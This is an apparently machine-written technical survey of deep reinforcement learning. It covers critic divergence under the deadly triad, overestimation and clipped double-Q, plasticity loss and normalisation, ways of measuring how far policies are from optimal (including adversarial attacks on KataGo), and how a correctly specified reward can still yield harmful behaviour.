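PPO and SAC both train a critic partly on its own predictions, which is called bootstrapping. The errors in these predictions shrink with each sweep if the values are stored in a table, but they can grow if a neural network estimates the values. When they grow, the policy trains on values that are far from its actual returns.

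### The deadly triad

Value estimates can diverge when a learner combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, a combination known as the deadly triad. With function approximation, states share parameters, so updating the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others. Off-policy data do not reflect how often the current policy visits each state. SAC has all three elements because its critics are neural networks, their training targets include predicted values, and its replay buffer holds steps from older policies.

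The smallest example, adapted from one that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1997, has two states and a critic with a single parameter, w. The critic values the first state at w and the second at 2w. The first state always leads to the second and every reward is 0, so the correct w is 0. Suppose the learner updates its estimate only at the first state. The prediction is w and the target is γ · 2w, so with step size η the update is

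w ← w + η(2γw − w) = w [1 + η(2γ − 1)]

With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, w grows by 8% per update, or about 2,200-fold in 100 updates. Each update moves the first state's value towards its target, but it raises the second state's value by twice as much, so the target moves further away. The growth occurs for any γ above 0.5, and a smaller step size only slows it.

Removing any one part of the triad stops the divergence in this example. With a separate table entry for each state, the first value would move to 0.9 times the second and stop. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return of 0, and w would shrink by 10% per update. With on-policy data, the learner would also update the second state's value each time it visited that state. If the episode ends there, that update has a target of 0 and multiplies w by 0.6, which more than cancels the 8% growth.

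Off-policy data can cause trouble even when it includes the second state. If that state leads back to itself 99% of the time and otherwise ends the episode, the policy spends about 100 steps there for each step in the first state. Training in those proportions quickly brings w to 0, but training on the two states equally often makes w grow by about 3% per pair of updates.

Neural networks are less predictable than this one-parameter critic. On-policy data guarantee convergence when the estimates are linear in the parameters, but Vernade and colleagues note that the usual critic update can diverge with nonlinear approximators. Researchers have proposed update rules with a sounder basis, but few practitioners use them. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recommends on-policy learning for better convergence but cites a case where it also diverged.

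Target networks, such as SAC's slowly updated copies of its critics, slow the growth in the two-state example but don't stop it. If a frozen copy has the value w̄, then w settles at 1.8w̄. Once the copy reaches that value, w moves towards 1.8 times the new value, and the cycle repeats. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) analyses target networks as a theoretical remedy, but only for linear critics.

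### How often deep networks diverge

In the largest early test of the triad, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues trained variants of the deep Q-network (DQN) on 57 Atari games. DQN, introduced in 2013, performs Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer. They ran each of 336 combinations of settings three times on every game. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 and any larger estimate had to be wrong.

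With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs produced such impossible values. The estimates often climbed above a million but never became infinite, and typically fell back below 100 later. In the two-state example, a critic with a second adjustable parameter can also produce values that seem to explode before they settle at 0.

| Change to plain Q-learning | Runs with impossible values |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps instead of 1 | fell from 94% to 21% |
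| Larger network instead of a small one | rose from 53% to 67% |
| Replaying steps with large errors much more often | rose from 52% to 77% |

Less bootstrapping helped and more strongly off-policy data hurt, as the triad suggests. The researchers had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less, but they diverged more, though they still played better. Runs with impossible value estimates usually scored badly. A few did reasonably well, presumably because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

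These runs were about a tenth of the usual length, so they are better evidence about early training than about late training. The most stable variant used a target network and corrected for overestimation, but about 10% of its runs still produced impossible values.

### Why noisy estimates come out too high

Q-learning uses the maximum of its value estimates in its target, and errors in those estimates can make that target too high on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5, although each estimate is correct on average.

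The bias grows with the number of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that if m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. That is 0.33 for two actions, 0.6 for four and 0.89 for the 18 possible moves of an Atari joystick.

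Bootstrapping then compounds the bias. Suppose every state has four equally good actions and fresh errors of this size. If the estimates are inflated by I on average, the next targets are inflated by γ(I + 0.6). The inflation levels off when the two are equal, at I = 0.6γ/(1 − γ), which is about 59 for γ = 0.99.

The critic's errors differ between states and actions, and bootstrapping spreads them, so the critic learns to rank actions incorrectly. An equal error in every value would not change which action looks best. In 2015 experiments, DQN's final value estimates were well above the returns its best policies earned. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores fell when the overestimation began.

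Double DQN, the fix from the same paper, chooses the next action with the current network but takes that action's value from the target network. If the two networks made independent errors, the average in the example with two actions would be 0. But the target network is an older copy of the current network and shares many of its errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the fix as partial.

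### Two critics and the cost of pessimism

Although SAC never takes an explicit maximum over actions, its actor moves towards actions with high estimated values, which are disproportionately the overestimated ones. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, measured this overestimation in DDPG, an older actor-critic method, on two simulated robots. They compared the critic's average prediction over 10,000 states with actual returns from 1,000 episodes and found that the predictions were clearly too high. Double DQN's approach helped little, because the policy changes so slowly that the current and target networks are nearly the same.

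TD3 trains two critics and uses the smaller of their predictions in the target. SAC does the same. Learning with this rule provably converges in problems with finitely many states and actions, but with neural networks the rule replaces overestimation with underestimation. If each critic's error is independently +e or −e with equal probability, the smaller estimate is e/2 too low on average.

SAC trains on the smaller of two critics' estimates, which penalises actions whose values are uncertain. Suppose a familiar action is worth 1 and each critic's error is ±0.2, while a rarely tried action is worth 1.5 and each error is ±1.5. If the errors are independent and either sign is equally likely, the smaller estimate averages 0.9 for the familiar action and 0.75 for the better one. More experience with the better action would reduce the errors, but training on these estimates makes the actor less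 likely to try it.

Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimation far preferable to overestimation. The actor avoids actions whose values are underestimated, so those errors spread less, and favouring states with reliable estimates makes updates safer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) agrees that underestimation is usually less dangerous, because it may slow improvement, whereas overestimation can pull the actor towards actions that only seem valuable.

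Underestimation mainly harms exploration. *MinMaxMin Q-learning* (2024) argues that a policy trained on the lower of the critics' estimates can concentrate around a suboptimal action and stop collecting the data that would correct the critics. However, neither bias is best for every task. *Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning* (2024) describes small-scale problems in which overestimation works better because the noisiest regions also offer high rewards.

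Changing the number of critics is too crude a way to balance overestimation against underestimation. Taking the minimum over more critics increases underestimation, and when *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) varied the number in SAC, no choice improved on the published results for simulated robots. Later methods adjust the amount of pessimism during training. *The Courage to Stop* (2025) cites one of these, from 2021, as a correction for TD3's underestimation.

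### Changing data and the primacy bias

In reinforcement learning, the examples and their correct answers change during training, whereas they stay fixed for a network that learns to label photographs. A better policy reaches new states and also changes the values of the old ones, because the return after an action depends on what the policy does next. Standing up has almost no value for a robot that always falls over, but it has a high value once the robot can walk, so the critic has to replace its earlier estimate.

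A replay buffer gives extra weight to early data, which comes from a policy that is still close to random. With SAC's usual settings and one update per new step, by the millionth step SAC has trained on the 1,000th step about 1,770 times and on the 500,000th only about 180 times.

Nikishin and colleagues named the resulting problem the primacy bias in 2022. In one experiment, SAC collected 100 steps of data on a four-legged running task, then made 100,000 updates on them before normal training began. The agent still couldn't learn the task after hundreds of thousands of new steps. They proposed periodically resetting the networks to random weights while keeping the replay buffer, so that each new network starts with a broader mix of data.

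The network may have memorised its early data, but Hussing and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2024. Early data cover only a small part of the possible actions, so the critic's values for the rest can diverge. A reset would fix either problem, so its success in the experiment is weak evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Loss of plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) measure a critic's plasticity by adding small random offsets to its outputs and training it to fit the shifted values. They record the share of the error that a fixed amount of training removes, which ranges from almost none for a network that has lost its plasticity to all of it for a fully plastic one.

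One experiment compared standard SAC with versions that reset the networks every 200,000 steps, used layer normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size), or did both. Each version trained for a million steps on three simulated tasks, with random noise in the observations or the actions and five random seeds per setting. Noise should average out if a network gives all its data equal weight, but if early data count for more, resets should help more as the noise increases.

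The prediction held for noise in the observations but not for noise in the actions, where resets helped by about the same amount at every noise level. On the four-legged running task, most runs that did no better than random had lost nearly all their plasticity. On an easier two-legged task, noise instead kept the networks more plastic, perhaps because it stopped them from settling too early on a simple behaviour. On a humanoid walking task, all four versions did about equally badly at the highest level of observation noise.

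The critics lost most of their plasticity very early in training. After each reset they lost some again, but less each time. This doesn't establish that lost plasticity caused the failures, since failure may itself reduce plasticity. The worst case was standard SAC on the four-legged task with strong noise, where the value estimates diverged and never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that preventing such divergence matters more than preventing overfitting to early data.

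### Collapsed networks that keep learning

Researchers often judge plasticity from a network's last hidden layer, whose outputs, called features, are the final layer's inputs. Two common warning signs are dormant units, which output almost nothing, and a low effective rank, which means the features vary in only a few independent ways. The final layer cannot give different values to two states with identical features.

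Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, tested whether this collapse or the growth of the estimates causes training to diverge. They ran SAC and TD3 612 times in total on five simulated robots, using critics with no normalisation and 2,048 units per layer instead of the usual 256. They counted a run as diverged when the critic's error or its predictions exploded.

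When SAC made 16 updates per step on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant, yet the return kept rising for 60,000 steps and no run diverged. The dormancy still did some harm, because runs with resets ended with higher returns for all six random seeds in the comparison. One run that continued to 200,000 steps finished with less than half its best return, as its value estimates grew past 1,000.

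On another walking task, with four updates per step, 31 of 64 runs that differed only in their random seeds diverged within 80,000 steps. When Bu and colleagues compared pairs of runs, the run whose estimates grew faster between steps 5,000 and 15,000 diverged first 78% of the time, and 98% of the time on a four-legged robot. The share of dormant units predicted divergence no better than chance.

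In the two-state example, w grows by the same percentage at every update. The growth rate of real critics fell as they grew, so extending the early trend predicted divergence on the walking task about 32,000 steps too soon. Ranking runs by growth rate was still useful, because stopping the fastest-growing ones at step 15,000 saved about 10% of the computation, even after counting the healthy runs stopped by mistake.

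### Representation collapse in PPO

PPO avoids much of the off-policy problem by collecting new data in every loop, but its networks still have to adapt to a changing policy. A collapse can also make clipping even less effective at limiting how far the policy moves. If two states share the same features, the policy must give each action the same probability in both states. Raising an action's probability in one state then raises it equally in the other, even if that probability has already reached the clipping limit there.

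In *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), Moalla and colleagues studied PPO on Atari games and simulated robots. They increased the number of passes over each batch, which made the data shift harder to cope with. The features lost rank, and the policy's performance eventually collapsed, whether or not the critic was doing well. Feature collapse and the failure of clipping made each other worse. Adding a loss that limited how fast the features changed reduced the damage.

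This qualifies the case for reusing data in PPO, because the convergence bound by Döring and colleagues doesn't account for what repeated training does to a network. Bu and colleagues mention a 2025 remedy for PPO that combines resets with distillation, in which a fresh network learns to imitate the old one.

### Normalisation and larger critics

Normalisation directly counters the growth of the estimates. In the two-state example, the states have features 1 and 2, and dividing each by its length turns both into 1. Both states then have the value w, and each update multiplies w by 1 + η(γ − 1), or 0.99, so w shrinks towards 0. However, the critic can no longer assign the two states different values. A larger network can avoid this problem because each state has many features, and rescaling preserves their relative sizes.

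Some tasks depend almost completely on normalisation. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trained policies to correct the actions of an existing controller. On a simulated peg-insertion task, critics without normalisation failed almost entirely. Layer normalisation and hyperspherical normalisation, which rescales features to a fixed length, both worked well, with little difference between them.

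Bu and colleagues tested layer normalisation on the walking task where about half of their runs had diverged. For each of 32 new random seeds, they trained one critic with it and one without. None of the normalised critics diverged, compared with 17 of the others. But in the 15 pairs where neither critic diverged, the median return was lower with normalisation, at 85 compared with 252 without. The runs lasted only 80,000 steps, so the normalised critics might have caught up later.

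Combining remedies doesn't always help. In Bordne and Biedenkapp's experiments with observation noise, agents did better with resets alone than with resets plus layer normalisation at every noise level tested. Agents with both kept losing some plasticity after each reset, while with resets alone the plasticity loss eventually became negligible.

Larger networks make these choices more important. In Bu and colleagues' tests on the walking task with 16 updates per step, none of the 24 runs with standard networks and batches diverged within 40,000 steps, but all ten runs with the wide networks and larger batches did. SimBa and BRO, two recent designs for large critics, therefore build in layer normalisation. Enlarging only the actor avoids divergence but seems to gain little. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) trained much larger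 actors without changing other settings, but returns barely improved when the critic stayed the same size.

*FlashSAC* (2026) combines several fixes for training robots with many joints. It normalises the network's weights and uses statistics from each training batch to normalise the signals inside the network. It passes the current and next states through the critic in one batch, because separate batches would put the prediction and its target on different scales.

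Its critic also predicts probabilities for a fixed list of possible returns instead of a single number. The average of those returns, weighted by their probabilities, always stays within the list's range, so the value estimates cannot grow without limit. They can still be wrong, because in the two-state example such a critic could get stuck at the top of its range, although the true value is 0.

SAC may need less pessimism if normalisation and resets keep its value estimates under control. *A Tutorial* (2025) notes that overestimation can encourage useful exploration in online learning, but it can also make the critic's parameters explode and the network lose its plasticity. It suggests that normalisation and resets could replace some of the methods that deliberately lower the estimates.

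### A new critic loss for language models

When PPO trains a language model, a few prompts with unpredictable returns can dominate the critic's training. A prompt that the model always answers correctly gives the same return every time, while the return for one that it answers correctly half the time varies unpredictably between 0 and 1. The usual squared error produces larger gradients for the unpredictable prompt, even if the critic correctly predicts its average return of 0.5.

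*EasyPPO* (2026) divides the loss at each point in the text by the standard deviation of the returns that follow. The noise in the gradient is proportional to this standard deviation, so the division removes that dependence. The best prediction at each point is still the expected return, because multiplying a loss by a positive number does not move its minimum. In a test on the language model Qwen3.5-9B, the change greatly reduced the link between how noisy a prompt's returns were and how much the prompt contributed to the gradient.

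Dividing by the standard deviation of the returns balances the noise but does not produce the well-behaved critic that PPO's convergence proofs assume. The network shares parameters between prompts, so when it can't fit them all, changing how heavily each prompt is weighted can change which ones it fits well. The standard deviation must also be estimated, with a lower limit so that the division does not produce huge values when the returns hardly vary.

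### A stable learner can still be slow

Even stable estimates would not guarantee that a learner finds an optimal policy in reasonable time. In *Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2025) study an idealised learner that cannot diverge. It starts with a set of candidate value functions and discards those that contradict the Bellman equation on the sequences it has tried.

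The task combines K independent logic puzzles into one. The learner must make the critical first choice in every puzzle before it continues with any of them, and its initial candidates give the right choice at most a 50% chance. One mistake makes the whole attempt fail, and the learner can't tell from the reward of 0 which puzzle caused the failure. Most candidates remain consistent with the failure, so the learner can discard very few.

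Pinon and colleagues prove that it needs at least 2^(K−1) steps on average for K puzzles, which is more than 500,000 steps for 20 puzzles. Standard solvers for such logic problems work directly with each puzzle's rules and avoid this growth.

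## How far from optimal are trained policies?

It is hard to measure how far a policy is from optimal because, for most tasks, nobody knows the optimal return. Researchers sometimes use an upper bound instead, the largest possible reward per step divided by 1 − γ. In the nine-square grid that bound is 10, while the optimal return is 0.6561, so an optimal policy would seem to fall 93% short. Human scores also stop being a useful reference once a program beats every human.

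Researchers have found better ways to measure how far trained policies are from optimal. They compare a learner's policy with its own best episodes, test policies in games small enough to solve exactly, and train opponents to beat a strong program.

### A learner's own best episodes

*Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) compares a policy's return with the best returns its learner produced during training. A wrapper around the algorithm records the return of every episode. The main benchmark is the average return of the top 5% of all episodes. A second version uses only the top 5% of recent episodes, which is fairer because a learner with a replay buffer can still train on them.

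To combine results from different games, Berseth divides the gap by the improvement that the best episodes represent:

(best − policy) / (best − starting policy)

A score of 0 means the policy earns as much as its best episodes, and a score of 1 means it earns no more than the starting policy did.

Berseth trained PPO and DQN on simulated robots and video games, with four random seeds each. Overall, the best experience during training was two to three times better than the learned policies' performance. On five Atari games chosen to represent the full collection, both algorithms kept only about 32% of the improvement found in their best experience. The figure was similar for recent episodes, so the good episodes were not just from an earlier stage of training. Longer training did not close the gap.

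The gap depended heavily on the task. On HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, PPO earned a high return and the gap was small. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards, the average return stayed near zero even though the learner kept producing episodes with much higher returns.

Berseth then added an exploration bonus called random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The returns of both algorithms rose, but their best episodes improved more, so the gap widened. Larger networks also widened the gap, both on the Atari game BattleZone, when an 18-layer network replaced the usual small one, and on HalfCheetah, as the number of layers rose from 4 to 256. Berseth concludes that better exploration may be partly wasted until networks learn more from the data it produces. This conclusion fits the problems with changing data and lost plasticity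 described in the previous section.

He also proposes that if two algorithms earn the same return, the one with the smaller gap is better. This is harder to accept, because the gap measures only what a learner found and failed to use. A robot in the grid that always pushes left has no gap, since it has never had a better episode, yet its suboptimality is 0.6561. For someone who wants a high return, the exploration bonus was an improvement despite the wider gap.

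### How much of the gap is luck?

The best episodes may also have been lucky. Suppose a game pays 1 or 0 on a coin toss, whatever the player does. Every policy is optimal and earns 0.5 on average, but the top 5% of episodes earn 1, which is twice the average. Berseth reports a gap of about this size.

Berseth tested this objection on deterministic versions of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Replaying the actions from the best episode always gives the same score, so some policy must achieve it. On Space Invaders, DQN's learned policy scored far below the replay, even with its exploration noise switched off. Luck in the environment cannot explain this gap. The learned policy is at least this far from optimal, because the optimal policy may score even higher than the replay.

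In Breakout, the occasional random moves DQN makes to explore often ruined a good game. Without them, its policy scored close to the average of its top 5% of episodes, though below its single best episode. So part of the gap between its usual score and its best episodes came from the random moves rather than a failure to learn.

The replay check shows that deep reinforcement learning can leave good experience unused, but it doesn't confirm the factor of two to three for games with randomness, because the top 5% in those games can exceed what any policy could score on average.

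### Games small enough to solve exactly

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) avoided the problem of an unknown optimum by computing it. They built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 tasks from common benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels from Procgen's generated video games, and 33 on small grid worlds. A program listed every reachable state, up to tens of millions per task, with the result of every action. They then used the Bellman equation to calculate the exact optimal return, as in the nine-square grid. To keep the tables manageable, they removed all randomness and limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps.

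Within five million steps, PPO reached an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 tasks and DQN in 117. At least one of them succeeded in 119 tasks, and both failed in the other 36. These counts measure how often the algorithms find an optimal policy, but not how far from optimal their policies are when they don't.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a simple property that separates the successes from the failures. A task has this property if it is optimal to choose, at every step, the action with the highest Q-value under a policy that always acts at random. About two thirds of the tasks have it.

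The nine-square grid has this property. Under random play, moving up from the start is worth about −0.01 and moving right about −0.14, because a robot that wanders near the fire often falls in. Choosing the move with the highest value each time takes the robot up and over the wall to the goal in five moves. The same rule would wrongly send the robot back left from the square to the right of the start, but the robot never goes there.

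The next table divides the 155 tasks by whether the rule works and whether PPO found an optimal policy:

| Best action under random play | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the tasks where the rule works and 29% of the others.

The rule alone is not enough, because a learner must also be able to estimate the values. In the 20-step chain from the section on exploration, the right first action has the higher value under random play, but only because it leads to a reward once in 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, attempts. To account for this, Laidlaw and colleagues define the effective horizon using a simple planning algorithm. At each step, the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions and follows each with m episodes of random play. It then commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With A actions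 to choose from, the cost per step grows as Aᵏ × m. The effective horizon is the H for which this equals Aᴴ:

H = k + log_A(m)

The algorithm needs T²Aᴴ steps of experience in total, where T is the length of an episode. In the chain, k is 1 and m must be several hundred thousand, so H is close to 20 and the total is in the hundreds of millions. If every right action instead gave an immediate reward of 1, one random episode per action would be enough, so H would be 1 and the total 800. Delaying dense rewards to the end of the episode need not increase H, because random play continues to the end anyway.

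This measure predicted PPO's results better than earlier theoretical bounds did. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of steps was 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 between PPO's and DQN's results. The measure also correctly predicted whether PPO would reach the optimum in 86% of tasks. The best earlier bound was right in 75%, and assuming that PPO always succeeds would be right in 61%. For DQN, the measure's advantage in predicting success was only one percentage point.

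The predictions were weaker for reward shaping, where the correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Calculating the measure H exactly requires the full table of states, which is unavailable for large tasks, and the theory doesn't account for a network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

In a follow-up study, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness to BRIDGE by giving each action a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. PPO then solved 96 of the 155 tasks and DQN solved 76. These figures may be slightly too high, because a task counted as solved if the average return over 100 test episodes reached the exact optimum at any of some 500 checks during training. A nearly optimal policy could therefore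 pass on a lucky check.

The same researchers tested an algorithm that explores only by acting randomly after the steps it has already learned and uses a neural network to estimate the values. It solved 69 tasks, including 85% of those that PPO and DQN both solved, but it solved none of the tasks that both failed. This suggests that PPO and DQN mostly succeed on tasks where random play already gives a usable signal.

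### Opponents trained to beat a Go program

Go is far too large to solve exactly, but researchers can still show that a Go player is not optimal. If the players take each colour equally often, an optimal player wins at least half its games on average against any opponent, so a player that averages less than half against some opponent is not optimal. A player's exploitability is the most that any opponent could gain beyond an even result, and every successful attack gives a lower bound on it.

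*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The number of positions the search examines per move, called visits, determines much of KataGo's strength.

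The researchers trained an adversary by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its likely replies but had no access to its weights. It started against early, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule against premature passing stopped this completely.

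A second adversary, trained against the program with this rule, found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the previous move. With 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans, KataGo lost 97.3% of games. With ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

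The adversary loses to amateurs and beats KataGo only because KataGo evaluates these ring-shaped groups incorrectly. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

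The result is consistent with KataGo's superhuman strength. KataGo trained against copies of itself, and it still has an excellent record against ordinary opponents. The adversary changes the environment by playing in a way that KataGo rarely met in training. A policy can therefore be close to optimal against its usual opponents and very far from optimal in the worst case.

### Attempts to defend Go programs

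KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon lost almost every game, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The first alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

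| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| More training of this kind, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Positions from newer attacks added, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The number of visits differs between rows, so the win rates can't be used to rank the defences. A win rate below 50%, as in the first and fourth rows, doesn't by itself prove that the program is suboptimal, although an attacker that loses to amateurs should hardly ever beat an optimal player. The attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell considerably with more search, to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

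All five attacks in the table exploit rings. Another attack on the December 2023 network exploited a different mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new attacker, using less than 5% of the computation spent on the program it attacked, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Defending against a known attack took little computation, and each round's program beat the earlier attackers. But what the program learned didn't carry over to slightly different rings, which a human finds no harder to handle.

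The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the usual network design can't be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays opponents with its own weaknesses gets little training signal to correct them. They suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks, or using methods designed to approach unbeatable play, such as the one used to train a strong program for the board game Stratego.

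### How many training runs a comparison needs

Estimates of suboptimality are also uncertain because the same algorithm can produce very different policies. The random seed determines the initial weights, the exploration noise and the order of the data, and changing only the seed can make a successful training run fail.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms, most of them variants of PPO, with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks in which simulated robots must earn reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit. They then calculated how uncertain the average final score would be with fewer seeds. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With ten seeds, it ranged from about ±5% on the easiest tasks to ±30% on the hardest.

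An interval can be narrow by chance. On two of the tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 did not. The usual formula also makes the interval too narrow when there are few seeds. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) multiplies the standard error by the usual 1.96, but with five seeds the multiplier should be 2.78 to allow for uncertainty in the estimated spread.

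The number of seeds needed to detect a difference Δ between two algorithms follows from a standard calculation. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about

n = 15.7 σ² / Δ²

seeds for each algorithm. For reinforcement learning on language models, *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives 16 seeds for an improvement of 5 percentage points and about a hundred for 2 points, which corresponds to a σ of about 5 points. Many published improvements are around 2 points, and almost nobody runs a hundred seeds.

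Testing one trained model more thoroughly doesn't solve this, because σ measures the spread between training runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates three sources of noise in a maze-like environment that generates new maps: the training seed, the maps chosen for the test and random events during the test. Reducing them requires more seeds, more maps and more test episodes, respectively.

Poor statistics have led researchers to report improvements that weren't real. Rawat describes a 2021 analysis by Agarwal and colleagues of a benchmark that limits Atari training to 100,000 steps. If researchers compared average scores from five runs per game, without error bars, a useless change would look beneficial about half the time, because one of two equally good algorithms always comes out ahead by chance. Several well-known improvements disappeared or reversed once Agarwal and colleagues accounted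 for the uncertainty.

One recommended measure is the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging so that a few extreme runs cannot decide the result. Bootstrap intervals, calculated from many random resamples of the runs, are also recommended and suit the skewed scores common in reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a study comparing many algorithms on many tasks must also correct for the number of comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons between equally good algorithms, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 64%.

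Berseth's four seeds are enough to make a twofold or threefold gap credible on tasks where the runs agree, but too few to rank PPO and DQN by small differences in how well they use their experience.

### Where deep reinforcement learning works well

PPO reached the exact optimum in 61% of the original BRIDGE tasks, although no theorem guaranteed that it would. Those tasks have short episodes, but deep reinforcement learning also succeeds on much larger problems. The Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo is newer, and even without search its network plays about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players. Professionals use KataGo to analyse their games, and *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses the program's evaluations of positions as measurements.

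Fast simulators have made it much faster to train successful robot control policies. In a CRAX task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, PPO completes 500 million steps in 13 minutes on a single graphics processor, and SAC takes 41 minutes. Neither algorithm was better overall on the four tasks where Tomilin and colleagues compared them. Some policies trained in simulators of this kind have worked on physical robots. Policies could still improve a lot on the hardest versions of the CRAX tasks, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remains largely unsolved.

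Berseth points to the strong results of OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which relied partly on fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has an advantage here because it starts from a base model. KataGo gets a similar advantage from self-play, because an opponent of equal strength gives it a realistic chance of winning at every stage of training.

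## How can a correct reward lead to behaviour nobody intended?

PPO missed the optimal policy in 60 of the 155 BRIDGE tasks. This matters because a correctly specified reward only ensures that the best policies in the training environment do what the designer wants. A policy that earns nearly the maximum reward may still behave very differently from what the designer intended.

Even when the reward is correct, unintended behaviour can arise in two ways. Training may stop short of the optimum, at a policy the designer dislikes. Or it may reach the optimum, but the policy may then behave in unintended ways in situations that training never covered. A wrong reward is a separate problem, as in the boat-racing game mentioned in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), where collecting power-ups earned more points than finishing the race.

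### A policy can be nearly optimal and harmful

Suppose a delivery robot can learn one of three policies. The intended policy delivers parcels carefully and earns 10 per episode. The idle policy stays at the depot and earns 0. The harmful policy delivers just as many parcels but knocks people over, which reduces its reward by 1 to 9. The designer would much rather the robot idle than hurt people.

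This reward is correctly specified, since only the intended policy is optimal, but it isn't rank-correct, because it ranks the harmful policy above the idle one. A learner that reaches 90% of the maximum return may have learned the harmful policy, and we can't tell from its return alone. A robot that starts out idle and learns the harmful policy increases its return from 0 to 9 while its behaviour gets worse. If idling had received a return of 9 and the harmful policy 0, a learner at 90% could have been the idle robot.

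Getting closer to the maximum return reduces the possible harm by an amount that depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty is 1 and the robot is harmful in a share p of episodes and careful in the rest, its expected return is 10 − p, so a robot at 99% of the maximum may still hurt someone in one episode out of ten. If the penalty is 100, the expected return is 10 − 100p, and even a robot at 90% of the maximum can do harm in at most 1% of episodes. In general, the share of harmful episodes is at most the suboptimality divided by the amount by which a harmful episode falls short of the optimal return. The theorems that prove PPO converges to a stationary point don't bound its suboptimality, so they don't bound this share either.

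Training can also favour the harmful policy for a while. In the three-action example from the section on exploration, the second-best action at first became more likely while the best action became less likely. If the second-best action is the harmful one, the policy does more harm as its expected reward rises.

SAC has a further way to miss the intended policy, since its entropy bonus changes which policy is best.

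### Robots stuck in local optima

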